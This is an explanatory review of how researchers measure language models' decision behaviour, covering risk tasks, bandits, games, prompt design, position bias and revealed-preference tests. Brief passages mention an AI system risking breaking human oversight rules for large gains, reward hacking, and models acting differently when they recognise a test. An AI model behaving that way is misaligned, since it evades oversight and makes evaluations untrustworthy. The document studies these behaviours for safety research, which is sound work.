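# How to describe the decision behaviour of language models with methods from cognitive science and game theory

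## What it means to measure how a language model decides

A large language model is a neural network that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word. People now let such systems negotiate, shop and advise on savings. Since about 2022, psychologists, economists and computer scientists have studied the resulting choices with methods developed for human subjects in their fields. The researcher puts a choice into words, records the answer, varies the numbers and the wording, and looks for an equation that reproduces the pattern of answers. The equation's parameters then describe the language model's behaviour, such as how much payoff it forgoes to avoid a gamble or how quickly it drops an option that has stopped yielding rewards. This method doesn't require a view about inner experience. In *Large language model psychometrics*, a review of the wider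 field, Ye, Jin and colleagues (2025) treat traits of this kind as systematic response patterns and make no claim about a psychological state behind them.

### Performance and behaviour

An ordinary benchmark yields a score, such as the share of questions a system answered correctly. The Balloon Analogue Risk Task, which psychologists introduced in 2002, shows how much a score can leave out. *CogBench* (Coda-Forno, Binz and colleagues, 2024) gave language models a text version in which each successful pump of an imaginary balloon earns one point. The player may stop at any time and keep the points, but loses everything earned on that balloon if it bursts. A player who never pumps therefore gets the same score, zero, as one who pumps every balloon until it bursts.

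In a similar case, Coda-Forno and colleagues found that LLaMA-2-70, an open model from Meta, and its conversational version LLaMA-2-70-chat performed equally well on the task but took risks in opposite ways. The score alone would not have shown this difference. For this reason, CogBench reports performance (the points) and behaviour (the average number of attempted pumps) separately.

A poor score is ambiguous in the same way. A language model that keeps refusing profitable gambles may have misjudged the odds, or it may have judged them correctly and favoured safety. *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (2026) criticises capability benchmarks for failing to distinguish the two. Many decisions also have no correct answer to score against. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, point out that when two goals conflict, such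 as high return and low risk, settling the tradeoff requires a preference as well as analysis. A language model can therefore reason well and still show no stable preference in its choices.

### The basic concepts in small numbers

Suppose a language model can choose between 8 points for certain and a lottery that pays 20 points with probability one half and nothing otherwise. The lottery's expected value is its average payoff, 0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × 0 = 10 points. An expected-payoff maximiser is an idealised chooser that always picks the option with the highest average payoff, so it would pick the lottery.

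Many people would take the 8 points, and a utility function can represent that preference by giving higher numbers to preferred outcomes. If the utility of a payoff is its square root, the sure 8 points are worth 2.83 and the lottery is worth 0.5 × 4.47 = 2.24, so the sure option has the higher utility. The two options would be equally good if the sure amount were 5 points. Prospect theory, a richer account of risky choice, adds a reference point, extra weight on losses and distorted probabilities.

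Real choosers, human or artificial, do not always pick the option they value more. The softmax choice rule allows for this by turning values into probabilities:

$$P(\text{lottery}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta (V_{\text{lottery}} - V_{\text{sure}})}}$$

Here $V$ is the value of an option and $\beta$ is the choice precision, which sets how strictly choices follow values. If the values are expected payoffs, the lottery's value is 2 higher than the other option's. The probability of choosing the lottery is then 0.5 with $\beta = 0$, 0.73 with $\beta = 0.5$, and 0.98 with $\beta = 2$.

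To find $\beta$, the researcher works backwards from the record. Say the language model faced this choice ten times and took the lottery in seven of them. The likelihood is the probability that the equation gives to exactly those ten answers. For $\beta = 0.5$ it is 0.73 multiplied by itself seven times, times 0.27 three times, or about 0.0022. For $\beta = 0$ it is 0.0010, and for $\beta = 2$ it is 0.000005. The peak lies near $\beta = 0.42$, and the equation with its parameter set there is a fitted model. (The word "model" thus does double duty in this field: the language model makes the choices, and the fitted model describes them.)

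Likelihood also lets researchers compare whole equations. The square-root utility function fits these ten answers poorly because it ranks the sure 8 points above the lottery. No positive $\beta$ makes it predict a majority for the lottery, so its best fit gives each option a 50% chance. Ten answers to one question are weak evidence, so real studies vary the payoffs across many questions.

In a bandit task, named after slot machines, the chooser has to learn the payoffs by trying the options. Suppose machine F has paid about 30 dollars on each of three plays, and machine J paid 25 on its only play. F is the better bet if only one play is left, but with six left, trying J may be worth a likely smaller payoff on that play, because one play is little evidence of J's average and the chooser can use the result in later plays. Psychologists call this directed exploration. Random exploration is noise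 in the choice that occasionally leads the chooser to pick the machine that looks worse. Fitted models of learning also include an equation for how each reward changes an option's estimated value.

When the payoff also depends on someone else's choice, the researcher writes a payoff table. In this one, each cell lists the row player's points first and the column player's second.

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
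|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Row defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A best response is the choice that earns a player the most, given what the other does. Here defecting is the best response to either move, since it earns 5 instead of 3 against cooperation and 1 instead of 0 against defection. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing only their own. Mutual defection is the only one in this table, although both players would earn more if both cooperated. If each 5 were a 2, cooperation would be the best response to cooperation, defection would still be the best response to defection, and both matching outcomes would be equilibria. A good choice would then depend on a forecast of what the other player will do. Level-k models describe such forecasts by the number of steps of reasoning they involve.

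We can learn little about how a language model decides from a single choice. A model that cooperates in the original game might put weight on its partner's points, expect to meet the partner again, or have misread the table.

### How text becomes a recorded choice

The simplest way to get a data point from a language model's text is to restrict the reply to one token. The prompt describes two options, labels them A and B, and asks for the letter only. The model computes a raw score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and a softmax formula turns the logits into probabilities. Before this step, the model's logits are divided by the sampling temperature, a setting that controls how random the choice of token is. If A has a logit of 3, B has a logit of 2, and all other tokens are negligible, the model picks A with probability 0.73 at a temperature of 1 and 0.88 at a temperature of 0.5.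 At temperatures near zero, it picks A almost every time.

This way of generating a token matches the softmax choice rule exactly. Buchanan and Foster prove that it is equivalent to the random utility model that economists have used since the 1970s, in which a chooser adds a random shock to the value of each option and picks the option with the highest total. Economists have to infer the values from human subjects' choices, but a researcher can read the corresponding logits directly in an open-weight language model, one whose internal computations anyone can inspect.

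Sampling temperature is different from choice precision. If one extra point of payoff widens the gap between two logits by $\kappa$, and the temperature is $\tau$, then choices follow payoffs with precision $\kappa / \tau$. Lowering the temperature therefore makes the choices look more decisive without changing the logits.

For closed commercial systems, the researcher usually has to ask the same question many times and count the answers, as one would with people, but this does not work for every analysis. Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026) tested twelve language models in *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* and dropped GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash from the analysis that needed logits or control over temperature, because these models offered neither. Reasoning models work through a problem at length before answering, so the recorded letter depends on the text that came before it. Buchanan and Foster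 liken the one-token choices in their study to fast, intuitive human judgement, and measurements of such choices may not hold for the same system after it has reasoned at length.

Some replies contain no usable choice. *CogBattery* (Hou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) ran 13 psychological tasks on 54 open-weight language models and counted invalid answers as wrong. That rule is sensible for tasks with a right answer, but it can't be applied to a choice between lotteries, where the researcher must decide whether a refusal is missing data or a kind of choice.

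### From intelligence tests to GPT-3

Psychological tests for machines are older than language models. Ye and colleagues trace them to a 1964 program that solved parts of intelligence tests, and by the early 2000s researchers used the term "psychometric AI" for systems built to excel at every established test of mental ability. While this earlier work aimed to build machines that could pass the tests, Binz and Schulz (2022), in *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3*, studied how a language model arrived at its answers, testing OpenAI's GPT-3 much as a psychologist tests a participant.

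Binz and Schulz began with twelve vignettes, short written problems mostly taken from famous experiments. GPT-3 solved six and made the mistakes people usually make on the other six. Small edits to the vignettes made its answers less like people's. One vignette shows four cards and asks which to turn over to test the rule that a vowel on one face means an even number on the other. GPT-3 correctly chose A and 7 when the cards were listed as A, K, 4 and 7, but chose A and K when they were listed as 4, 7, A and K. In another vignette, 15% of a city's cabs were blue and 85% were green, yet GPT-3 put the chance that a cab in an accident was black at 20%, even though no cabs were black. Because GPT-3 had probably met the original problems in its training text, Binz and Schulz gave more weight to new tasks generated by a computer program.

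The largest version of GPT-3 chose better than chance on more than 13,000 generated gambles, but somewhat worse than people. Three smaller versions did no better than chance. The largest version also showed three of the six human biases that led to prospect theory, including a preference for guaranteed outcomes over slightly better gambles.

Later researchers kept returning to the bandit result. In the horizon task, a player first sees four plays on two machines and then makes either one free choice or six. In some games, the first plays show one machine three times and the other only once. People pick the less familiar machine more often when they have six choices ahead, which is a sign of directed exploration. GPT-3 had lower regret, the average shortfall from the better option, than people did (2.72 against 3.24). Yet the number of choices ahead had no detectable effect on whether it tried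 the less familiar machine (a coefficient of −0.15 with a standard error of 0.27), and it leaned towards the machine it had already seen more often. People started the long games worse than GPT-3 and improved more as they went. Six choices were apparently too few for people to make up what they lost by exploring, so a player who hardly explored could achieve lower regret.

This finding about GPT-3 does not fully carry over to its successors. *Comparing Exploration-Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans* (2025) reports that enabling a thinking mode increased directed exploration and lowered regret. Some language models behaved much like people when the slot machines' payoffs stayed fixed, but directed exploration almost vanished again when the payoffs drifted over time.

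### CogBench

Binz and Schulz studied one family of language models. Two years later, CogBench ran a fixed set of seven experiments on 35 models and derived ten behavioural measures from the results.

| Experiment | Behavioural measures |
|---|---|
| Judging which urn a ball came from | Weight on prior odds; weight on new evidence |
| Horizon task | Directed exploration; random exploration |
| Bandit task whose better machine switches | Match between stated confidence and accuracy |
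| Four interleaved bandit tasks | Learning rate; extra learning from good surprises |
| Two-step treasure hunt | Use of a model of the task ("model-basedness") |
| Money now or more money later | Preference for early payment |
| Balloon task | Risk-taking |

The two-step treasure hunt is designed to measure behaviour separately from performance. A spaceship usually flies to the planet the player selects, but sometimes flies to the other one. Suppose it flies to the other one and the player finds treasure there. A player who repeats whatever preceded a reward will select the same planet as before, while a player who understands the flight odds will select the planet with the treasure, because that is the likelier way to get back to it. Both strategies earn the same on average, so researchers can tell which one a player uses only from the pattern of repeated choices.

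Almost every well-known language model in CogBench scored higher than people on the horizon task while exploring less, so this pattern was not unique to GPT-3. Coda-Forno and colleagues then asked which features of a language model are associated with which behaviours. They used multilevel regression, a statistical method that predicts a measure from several features at once and accounts for related cases. Otherwise, the analysis would treat LLaMA-2-70 and its chat version as independent evidence.

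Larger language models performed better on average (a coefficient of 0.28) and were more model-based (0.48). The amount of training data and whether it included computer code made no clear difference to either. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, a stage of training that rewards answers human raters prefer, was associated with a closer match between confidence and accuracy (0.46). It was also associated with modestly more human-like behaviour overall, with an average distance from the human profile that was 11.7% smaller across the ten measures. Proprietary models took more risks than open-source ones, the opposite of what Coda-Forno and colleagues had predicted.

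These results are associations, and they come from an uneven sample. Of the 35 language models, 24 were versions or descendants of LLaMA-2, and for the proprietary systems the researchers had to rely on their best available knowledge of basic facts such as size. Coda-Forno and colleagues raised the count to 40 in the version they published later in 2024. All of these models belong to an earlier generation, but the practice of reporting behaviour alongside performance has lasted.

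Hou and colleagues have since extended the comparison with people by measuring errors in each condition, which shows the size of an effect as well as its direction. In their version of the Stroop task, the player must name a colour and ignore a conflicting word. The conflict lowers people's accuracy from 97.6% to 92.5% and the language models' accuracy from 92.6% to 55.5%. Nearly all of the models answered without a reasoning stage.

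### What the descriptions are for

The most immediate reason to measure how a language model decides is that people delegate decisions to it. They can't say in advance how to settle every tradeoff, so the model's defaults determine the choices their instructions don't cover. All twelve language models that Buchanan and Foster tested on investment choices were averse to risk, but to different degrees, so a client choosing from the same assets would end up with a different portfolio depending on which model they used.

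A description is more useful if it predicts choices in situations nobody has tested. Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) build risk profiles for this purpose in *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*. They note that a user may well want a system to be careful with medical decisions and bold in a board game, but the more its attitude to risk changes with the setting, the less a laboratory measurement predicts about the next setting. Predictions also go out of date when a developer replaces the system. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) provides a set of 38 games, already used to collect 826,990 decisions, which researchers can run again on each new generation to see what has changed.

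Some social scientists now use language models as stand-ins for people, so it matters whether the models choose for human reasons. *Decision Models as Scalable Economic Surrogates that Capture Human Variation* (2026) lists political preferences, consumer choices and economic games among the applications. Sun and colleagues asked twelve language models to choose between standard and premium products, and framed the purchase either as a treat or as a routine errand. All twelve chose the premium product more often when the purchase was framed as a treat, as people do. According to the theory they were testing, this framing makes people care more about quality and less about price. Only 26% of the combinations of language model and framing cue showed both shifts. An economist who used such a model to forecast how shoppers respond to a price rise could therefore be wrong, even if the model had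 matched shoppers' choices under both framings.

Safety researchers want to know a system's dispositions before it can act on them. Mikaelson and colleagues give the example of an AI system that tolerates enough risk to break the rules of human oversight when the possible gain is large. Asking about lotteries is a harmless way to look for such a tendency, but they warn that the answers may not predict what a system does when it acts on its own. They leave it to future work to test whether their profiles predict conduct such as reward hacking, in which a system earns a high score by exploiting flaws in how its developers measure success.

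## Designing the task and collecting the choices

How much a researcher has to check a measurement depends on its purpose. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (Lin, 2026) separates four uses of a language model: as a tool, as the object of evaluation, as a simulator of people, and as a model of human cognition. A tool that sorts texts only has to sort them well. A researcher who claims that a model is averse to risk needs evidence that the measurement is stable, and one who claims that it can stand in for shoppers also needs a human sample. Lin's workflow has six stages: fix the claim, test the instrument (here, the set of prompts), design the experiment, run and document it, analyse the data, and draw only conclusions that the earlier stages support. A researcher who compares conditions with an untested prompt can't tell whether a difference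 comes from the conditions or from the prompt's wording.

### New stimuli or classic ones

Classic experiments come with decades of human data, but the training text of language models also describes them, often with the expected results. Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, ran each of several experiments in two versions, one from the textbook and one with the same structure but invented content. One was Asch's conformity experiment, in which a participant matches lines by length after several of the experimenter's confederates have all given the same wrong answer. About a third of people go along with the group.

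In Bose's version, scripted agents played the confederates. Llama 3.3 70B, told that it was in a replication of Asch's experiment and that it valued group harmony, conformed in 46.2% of trials with lines. When strings of invented symbols replaced the lines, it conformed in 3.8%. Most of Llama's apparent conformity therefore depended on the textbook material. With the same instructions, the conformity rate of OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120B fell only from 96.7% to 85.8%. The comparison is imperfect because the Llama models had error rates of up to 10% on the symbols even without a group.

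Invented content can also change the problem. In an anchoring task, the prompt mentions a number before asking for an estimate, and people's estimates typically move about half as far as that number does. The number had no effect on gpt-oss-120B's answers to general-knowledge questions, but the model's estimates of invented quantities moved almost one for one with it. Bose points out that following the number may have been reasonable, because it was the only information the prompt gave about the invented quantity, so the result does not necessarily show an extreme bias.

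Generating gambles with a program avoids both problems, but the choice of numbers still matters. Buchanan and Foster built 170 investments from 17 expected returns and ten levels of risk. To estimate risk attitudes, they left out pairs in which one investment was better on both return and risk, because choices between them give little information about how a model trades one against the other. They then used an algorithm to pick the 680 pairs that best separated the effect of return from the effect of risk. If extra risk were always proportional to extra return, no later analysis could separate their effects.

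### Whether the model recognises the experiment

A prompt can reveal that it is part of an experiment even when its content is new. Bose therefore also compared prompts that named the experiment with prompts that presented it as a routine task. On the line task without a personality instruction, none of the three models conformed when the prompt described a routine group task. Naming the experiment left the conformity rates of both Llama models at or near zero but raised that of gpt-oss-120B to 83.3%. gpt-oss-120B stated the correct line in its answers but then followed the group, so it probably had not misjudged the lines. Naming the experiment had no such effect on the sunk-cost effect, the human tendency to continue a bad project because of money already spent. gpt-oss-120B, the only model Bose tested for this tendency, showed essentially none of it in any condition.

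In these results, the researcher supplied the name. The 2026 evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they identify a test unaided. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) contrasts two findings. Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff found that open-weight reasoning models' written remarks about being tested had little causal effect on their benchmark behaviour. Aranguri and Bloom found that such remarks made one model, Kimi K2.5, refuse more requests on a safety benchmark. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) distinguishes recognising a test from acting on that recognition, and cites earlier work in which only five of 25 models showed a compliance gap above 1%.

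Most of this work concerns safety tests and may not carry over to lotteries. An easy precaution is to leave the experiment's name and vocabulary out of the prompt, and to run a separate labelled version to see how much the label changes the choices.

### Neutral or story wording

Experimental economists prefer neutral instructions because a story can introduce goals that the payoffs leave out. With language models, however, a bare payoff table may elicit the textbook solution. *GT-HarmBench* (2026) added explicit payoffs to realistic stories built on the Prisoner's Dilemma and on Chicken, a game in which each player wants the other to give way. Averaged over 14 models, choices that fit a Nash equilibrium rose by 7.7 percentage points, and choices that served the players' joint welfare fell by 10.6. When the prompt contained only payoffs, the vast majority of models played the Nash equilibrium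 of the Prisoner's Dilemma. A story is closer to how people will use the system, but it leaves the researcher less certain which goals influenced the model's choices.

Since neither wording is the correct one, the safest design uses several. Dong, Kunievsky and Evans (2026), in *Measuring Behavior Portability in Large Language Models*, wrote many versions of seven economic tasks that differed in framing and style but had identical payoffs. They fitted an equation to a model's choices in some of the versions and used it to predict choices in a version they had held back. They then compared those predictions with those of the same equation fitted directly to the held-back version. If a model responded only to payoffs, the two sets of predictions would agree. They report the distance between them as a worst-case bound. A distance of 0.1 means that no performance score that runs from 0 to 1 can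 differ by more than 0.1 on average between the two fitted equations. Equations fitted to other wordings often predicted the choices in a held-back version noticeably worse than equations fitted directly to it.

How much wording affects a model's choices depends on what changes in the wording. *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action* (2026) put a suggested answer into two social dilemmas and found that the phrasing of the suggestion mattered more than which model was playing. The suggestion had little influence when phrased as a permission and much more when phrased as an instruction. Arguably, a helpful system ought to treat the two differently, because they mean different things. *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment* (2026) found that the choice of model mattered more than the type of prompt in the centipede game, where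 two players take turns deciding whether to stop the game or pass. A researcher can't know in advance which case applies, so a study with a single wording can't support a general statement about the model.

### Fresh context or running history

Each prompt can start a new session or include the earlier questions and answers. A new session is better for a set of unrelated gambles. If the prompt includes the model's previous answers, the model may stay consistent with them, which makes its preferences look more stable than they are. Buchanan and Foster isolated every query for this reason. Learning tasks and repeated games require a history. In long ones, the text can exceed what the model can process at once, and the early rounds then drop out.

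Some researchers save money by putting all the questions into one prompt. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models*, tested this with 25 decisions about dividing a budget. They scored how consistent the answers were with some utility function, where 1 is perfect consistency. When the models got the questions about risk one at a time, with the history attached, Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.953 and Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.980. With all 25 in one prompt, their scores fell to 0.841 and 0.739, while GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 stayed at 0.999 or above. The batch format therefore makes small models look less rational than the one-at-a-time format does, which distorts comparisons between small and large models.

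### Choice, explanation or long reasoning

Replies are easiest to record when the model answers with the letter of a listed option, but listing options can change its behaviour. When Wang and colleagues replaced a free choice of number with 21 listed options in five game situations, the answers of the four models they tested shifted significantly in 55% of the comparisons. They recommend open answers wherever the task allows. An open answer works for a question about how much to give away, but a choice between two lotteries has to present both options.

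Asking a model to explain its choice can also change the choice. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) found that requests for an explanation systematically shifted risky choices, and that reasoning models were less sensitive than conversational ones to such changes in presentation. In experiments by Dong and colleagues, step-by-step reasoning made behaviour more stable across wordings on average, though in some cases it didn't help. The response format should match the use the researcher wants to describe. Written reasoning is useful in a pilot, where it can show that a model has misread the payoffs, but Lin warns that it may be made up to fit the answer.

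Other additions to the prompt also need a reason. Wang and colleagues gave the models personas, such as an age or an occupation. None of these changed the consistency scores, but 35.7% of the comparisons in the games shifted. Bose found a stronger effect in a task about returning favours. Whether or not it had received a favour first, a model described as agreeable always complied with a costly request and one described as sceptical almost never did, so the experiment could not measure whether the models returned favours. Wang and colleagues advise using personas only when they are the research question, and adding worked examples and comprehension questions when a task is complex.

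### Correcting for option order

Language models often favour an option because of its label or its place in the list. Most measurements of this bias come from tasks in which models compare texts, and the results vary widely. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) reports that swapping the order of two summaries reversed the verdict in 24% to 53% of pairs, depending on the model. In *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026), the share of items decided by position ranged from 8% to 84% across 27 runs, with a median of 40%.

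The remedy is to ask every question twice, swapping the contents of the two options the second time. Suppose the researcher can read the logits for the earlier choice between a lottery and 8 points for certain.

| Layout | Option A | Option B | Logit of A minus logit of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Lottery | Sure 8 points | 1.6 |
| Swapped | Sure 8 points | Lottery | 0.4 |

Let $v$ be the model's preference for the lottery and $p$ the advantage of being option A. In the original layout both favour A. In the swapped layout the preference works against A, while the position still favours it:

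$$v + p = 1.6, \qquad -v + p = 0.4$$

Half the difference between the two gaps gives the preference, $v = (1.6 - 0.4)/2 = 0.6$, and half their sum gives the position effect, $p = 1.0$. At a temperature of 1, the raw gap of 1.6 corresponds to a 0.83 probability of choosing the lottery, and the corrected gap of 0.6 to a probability of 0.65. A researcher who used only the original layout would have reported a strong preference for the lottery, when most of the gap was due to the letter A.

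Averaging the two choice probabilities instead, 0.83 and 0.40 in the example, gives 0.62, which is slightly too low. The error grows with the position effect. If $p$ were 4, the model would choose the lottery with probability 0.99 in one layout and 0.03 in the other, and the average of 0.51 would make it look almost indifferent, although its preference would be the same. Cai, Fan and colleagues (2026) show in *DIAL* that averaged probabilities generally no longer fit the standard model of paired comparisons, so they correct on the logit scale.

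Closed models make this harder, because a researcher can't compute a logit from twenty A's in twenty trials. *Utility Engineering* (2025) treats a model that picks A in both orders as indifferent, and supports this by showing that utility functions fit much better after averaging over the two orders. Some caution is needed, because in the calculation with $p = 4$ a model with a weak but real preference would produce nearly the same record. Buchanan and Foster found that position mattered mainly when the options were identical or nearly so.

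Swapping the contents of the options removes the effects of letter and position together. To separate the two effects, *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* (2025) reversed the order and the labels independently, which gave four versions of each question. Familiar option names can also influence the choice, so *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (2026) renamed the moves in rock-paper-scissors and kept the payoffs.

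### Temperature, repeats and reliability

Wang and colleagues reviewed twelve published experiments, which used sampling temperatures from 0 to 1. In their own tests, changing the temperature within this range made no difference to the consistency scores, and they recommend the provider's default. But the defaults for their four models were 1, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.7. Choice precision depends directly on temperature, so comparing precision between models requires the same temperature for all of them. Buchanan and Foster used 1 throughout.

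The number of repeats depends on the accuracy the researcher needs. If a model picks the lottery with probability 0.65, ten independent answers estimate that probability to within about ±0.30 with 95% confidence. A hundred answers give ±0.09, and about 350 give ±0.05. Lin suggests setting such a target in advance and sampling until the data meet it. Repeats are needed even at a temperature of zero, because rounding errors and changes in the provider's infrastructure can still alter the outputs.

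Early studies showed that one answer per task is not enough to describe a model's behaviour. In *(Ir)rationality and Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models*, Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2024) gave seven models twelve classic reasoning tasks, ten times each. The same model would solve a task on one attempt and reason illogically on the next. Even the best model, GPT-4, gave a correct answer with correct reasoning in only 69.2% of cases.

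Test-retest reliability is agreement between repeats of the same question, and parallel-forms reliability is agreement between different wordings of it. A model can have the first without the second. *JEV versus LLMs* (2026) tested JEV, a model that compares statements in pairs, on replications of political science studies. When the researchers sent 493 identical requests again, JEV picked the same winner in 98.6% of cases. When they reversed the order of the statements, 8.8% of the verdicts flipped in one study and 8.5% in another. They would have missed most of that instability if they had only repeated the requests. The direction of the flips also differed between the two studies, which is a reason to test every pair in both orders rather than estimate one position effect and subtract it everywhere.

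### Invalid answers and model versions

Researchers commonly discard invalid answers and keep asking until they have enough valid ones. Of the twelve studies that Wang and colleagues reviewed, only four reported how many answers they had lost. The number can be large. In Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi's study, Llama 2 70B gave no answer in 41.7% of cases.

Suppose a model answers 100 questions with 45 choices of the lottery, 15 choices of the sure amount and 40 refusals. Excluding the refusals, it chose the lottery 75% of the time. *Mimicry without understanding* (2026) coded unclear answers as halfway between the two options, which would give 65% here. If the model had answered every question, the figure could have been anywhere from 45% to 85%, so reporting that range is more honest than using either rule.

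Refusals are most harmful when their rate differs between conditions. Bose asked gpt-oss-120B to divide points between members of two arbitrary groups. In one condition, it refused 23.8% of the time without a persona and about 2% with one, so the remaining answers came from differently filtered samples. Bose's software at first classified these refusals as unreadable output because it couldn't process their curly apostrophes.

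Researchers should also record the exact model version, the date, the settings, the prompts and the raw answers. Providers update models without notice, and Lin cites substantial changes in GPT-4's performance between March and June 2023. Using a dated identifier such as gpt-4o-2024-08-06 offers some protection against such changes. Lin also recommends APIs over chat websites, where stored memories or custom instructions can affect the answers.

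### The reference and the sample

An estimate means little until the researcher says what to compare it with. The choices of an expected-payoff maximiser can be calculated exactly, without collecting data, and they suit tasks in which more points are simply better. They are a poor standard for risk or generosity, which are matters of preference. Comparing models with each other helps someone choose between products, provided that all the models were given the same prompts, but it doesn't show whether any of them behaves like a person.

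To compare a model with humans, the researcher needs people who did the same task. Many published comparisons instead use numbers from older experiments. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026) gives an example in which GPT-3.5 cooperated in 65% of one-shot Prisoner's Dilemmas, against 37% for humans, where the human figure came from the literature. Differences in instructions or stakes could account for part of such a gap. In *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026), Hoq and Weninger avoided this problem by turning each human observation from a survey experiment into a prompt and running identical analyses on both sets of answers. The models reproduced several effects in the right direction, but the size of the effects varied from model to model.

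A thousand answers from one model describe one subject very precisely, rather than a thousand participants. In the games Wang and colleagues used, the spread of answers relative to the possible range was 0.231 for people, 0.054 for GPT-4o and 0.030 for DeepSeek-V3. Treating such samples as a population can create an artificial effect. In Bose's version of the false-consensus task, models stated a preference and estimated how many others shared it. People usually overestimate this number. The models underestimated it by 3.8 to 18.5 points, but only because the "others" were copies of the same model and agreed with each other far more than people do.

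The unit of analysis depends on the claim. If the claim is about one model across wordings, the unit is the wording, so ten wordings with 100 answers each give ten independent units. If the claim is about language models in general, the unit is the model. Lin advises treating results from fewer than five models as a description of those models only.

### Signs that a study collected its data badly

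- The stimuli are famous problems in their original wording, or the prompt names the experiment.
- There is one wording per condition, or the wordings differ in more than the factor under study. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) found different cooperation rates in different languages, but the Arabic and Chinese prompts also stated the objective differently, so its authors decline to credit the language.
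- Each option always has the same label and place, and the authors don't report how often a swap changes the answer.
- The authors tuned the prompt on the same questions they report, or don't mention the prompts they tried and dropped.
- The only evidence of reliability is that the model repeated itself.
- The number of refusals is missing, or the authors pooled refusals with formatting errors.
- The model has a name but no dated version. A label ending in "latest" has the same defect, and one of the twelve identifiers in Buchanan and Foster's study does.
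- Very small p-values rest on thousands of answers from a handful of models.
- The human figures come from another experiment with other instructions.
- The raw answers are unavailable. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) at first reported that rewording a bluffing game had eliminated bluffing, and corrected those numbers in its second version. Outsiders can catch such an error only if they can recount the answers.

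## Testing whether the choices are consistent

A fitting program returns a risk-aversion parameter for any set of answers, even random ones. Before estimating a preference, a researcher therefore has to check that the answers could have come from a stable preference. Suppose a language model picks investment A over B, B over C, and C over A. No utility function can reproduce this cycle, because A would need a higher number than B, B higher than C, and C higher than A. A trader could also exploit the cycle by charging the model's owner a small fee for each swap until the model is back at the investment it started with. Economists call this a money pump.

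Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) found in *Sparks of Rationality* that models without a thinking mode often failed basic consistency tests, and therefore estimated utility functions only for reasoning models.

### The axiom and the efficiency index

In the classic test, a model divides a budget between two goods, and the researcher changes the prices from round to round. If the model buys one bundle when it could have afforded another, its choice reveals that it ranks the first at least as high. If the other bundle was cheaper, the model must rank the first higher, because it could have bought the other bundle plus more of either good.

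Write $p_t$ for the prices in round $t$ and $x_t$ for the bundle bought, so that $p_t \cdot x_t$ is the money spent. Bundle $x_t$ is directly revealed preferred to $x_s$ if $p_t \cdot x_s \le p_t \cdot x_t$, and revealed preferred if a chain of such comparisons leads from one to the other. The generalised axiom of revealed preference (GARP) requires that

$$\text{if } x_t \text{ is revealed preferred to } x_s, \text{ then } p_s \cdot x_t \ge p_s \cdot x_s .$$

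In other words, a model must never buy one bundle when another that its choices have revealed to be at least as good costs less in that round. Here is a violation by a model with 10 to spend in each round.

| Round | Prices | Bundle bought | Its cost | Cost of the other bundle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 2) | (2, 4) | 10 | 8 |
| 2 | (2, 1) | (4, 2) | 10 | 8 |

In round 1 the model could have bought (4, 2) and had 2 left to spend, so its choice of (2, 4) reveals a strict preference for (2, 4). In round 2 its choice reveals the opposite preference. Both times it bought more of the more expensive good.

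According to Afriat's theorem, which the economist Sydney Afriat published in 1967, choices satisfy GARP if and only if there is a continuous, increasing and concave utility function for which every purchase was the best one the chooser could afford. The researcher can test the choices without guessing the function's formula. Passing the test doesn't identify the function, since many different ones can usually fit the same purchases.

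GARP either holds or fails, so Afriat also proposed the critical cost efficiency index, which measures how badly it fails. A comparison counts only if the unchosen bundle cost no more than a share $e$ of the money spent. The index is the largest $e$, up to 1, below which no contradiction remains. In the example, each unchosen bundle cost 8 when 10 was spent, so both comparisons count when $e$ is above 0.8 and neither counts when it is below. The index is therefore 0.8, which means that some utility function ranks each purchase above every bundle that was more than 20% cheaper.

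The index can miss a GARP violation and equal 1 when two bundles cost exactly the same (Andrews, 2026, *Revealed Rationality*). Drawing prices at random from a continuous range avoids such ties, provided that the model always spends its whole budget.

A high index means little if random choices could easily produce one. A chooser that picks a random point on each of the two budget lines in the example contradicts itself only if it buys less than 3⅓ of the first good in round 1 and less than 3⅓ of the second good in round 2. Each of these has a probability of one third, so the chooser passes eight times in nine. Two budgets with the same prices but different amounts of money can't produce a violation at all.

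To measure the power of a test, researchers simulate random choosers on the same budgets. In *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2023), 99.9% of the simulated choosers violated GARP over 25 rounds. In *Experimental evidence of physician social preferences*, 25,000 random choosers had a mean index of 0.60. People also find long tests hard to pass. *GARP-EFM* (Aguiar and Kashaev, 2026) uses data from an experiment with three goods and 50 rounds, in which only 20 of 154 people satisfied GARP and the mean index was 0.870.

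### Budget tests since GPT-3.5

Chen and colleagues ran the first GARP tests of a language model, on GPT-3.5-Turbo. Each of four tasks had 25 rounds, in which the model divided 100 points between two risky assets, between payment today and payment in a month, between itself and a stranger, or between meat and tomatoes. The researchers repeated each task 100 times and gave the same tasks to 347 people. They also tested two changes of format. In one, they stated prices as points per unit instead of units per point. In the other, they replaced the free division of points with a choice among 11 options.

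| Mean efficiency index | People | GPT-3.5 | Prices turned round | 11 options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | 0.980 | 0.998 | 0.901 | 0.843 |
| Time | 0.985 | 0.997 | 0.884 | 0.908 |
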